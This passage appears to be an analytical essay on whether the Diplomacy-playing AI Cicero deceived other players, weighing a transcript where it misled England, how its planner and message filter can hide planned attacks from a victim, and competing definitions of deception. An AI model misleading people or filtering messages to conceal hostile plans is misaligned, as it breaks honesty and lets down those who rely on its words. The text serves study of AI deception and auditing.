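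The transcript is strong evidence that Cicero misled England, but weaker evidence that the deception was planned. Cicero recomputed its plan after every message, so the plan could have changed between the two conversations and then changed back. The promise was also conditional, and an intent, which is a list of orders, can't express a condition, so the language model may have added the promise itself. To find out whether the deception was planned, someone would have to check whether the attack was in the plan when Cicero wrote to England.

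However, Cicero's design gives the critics some support even if every intent was honest. When Cicero plans an attack with an ally, its planner accounts for the victim not knowing about it, and its value-based filter can reject messages that would warn the victim. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this as filtering to conceal hostile plans. The paper classifies Cicero as deceptive but acknowledges that its developers were aiming for honesty.

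The disagreement is partly about what counts as deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth, and their definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or intentions. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception because it affects what the listener believes and does. Cicero's developers deny that it lies intentionally. Cicero could therefore deceive by the first two definitions without misstating its current plan.

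For faithfulness, the agent's plan at the time of each message matters more than the label. A robot or car would need to log its current plan with every report, and then its physical actions, to allow the same comparison. The draft standard for robot event recorders lets manufacturers decide whether to store replies and decisions.
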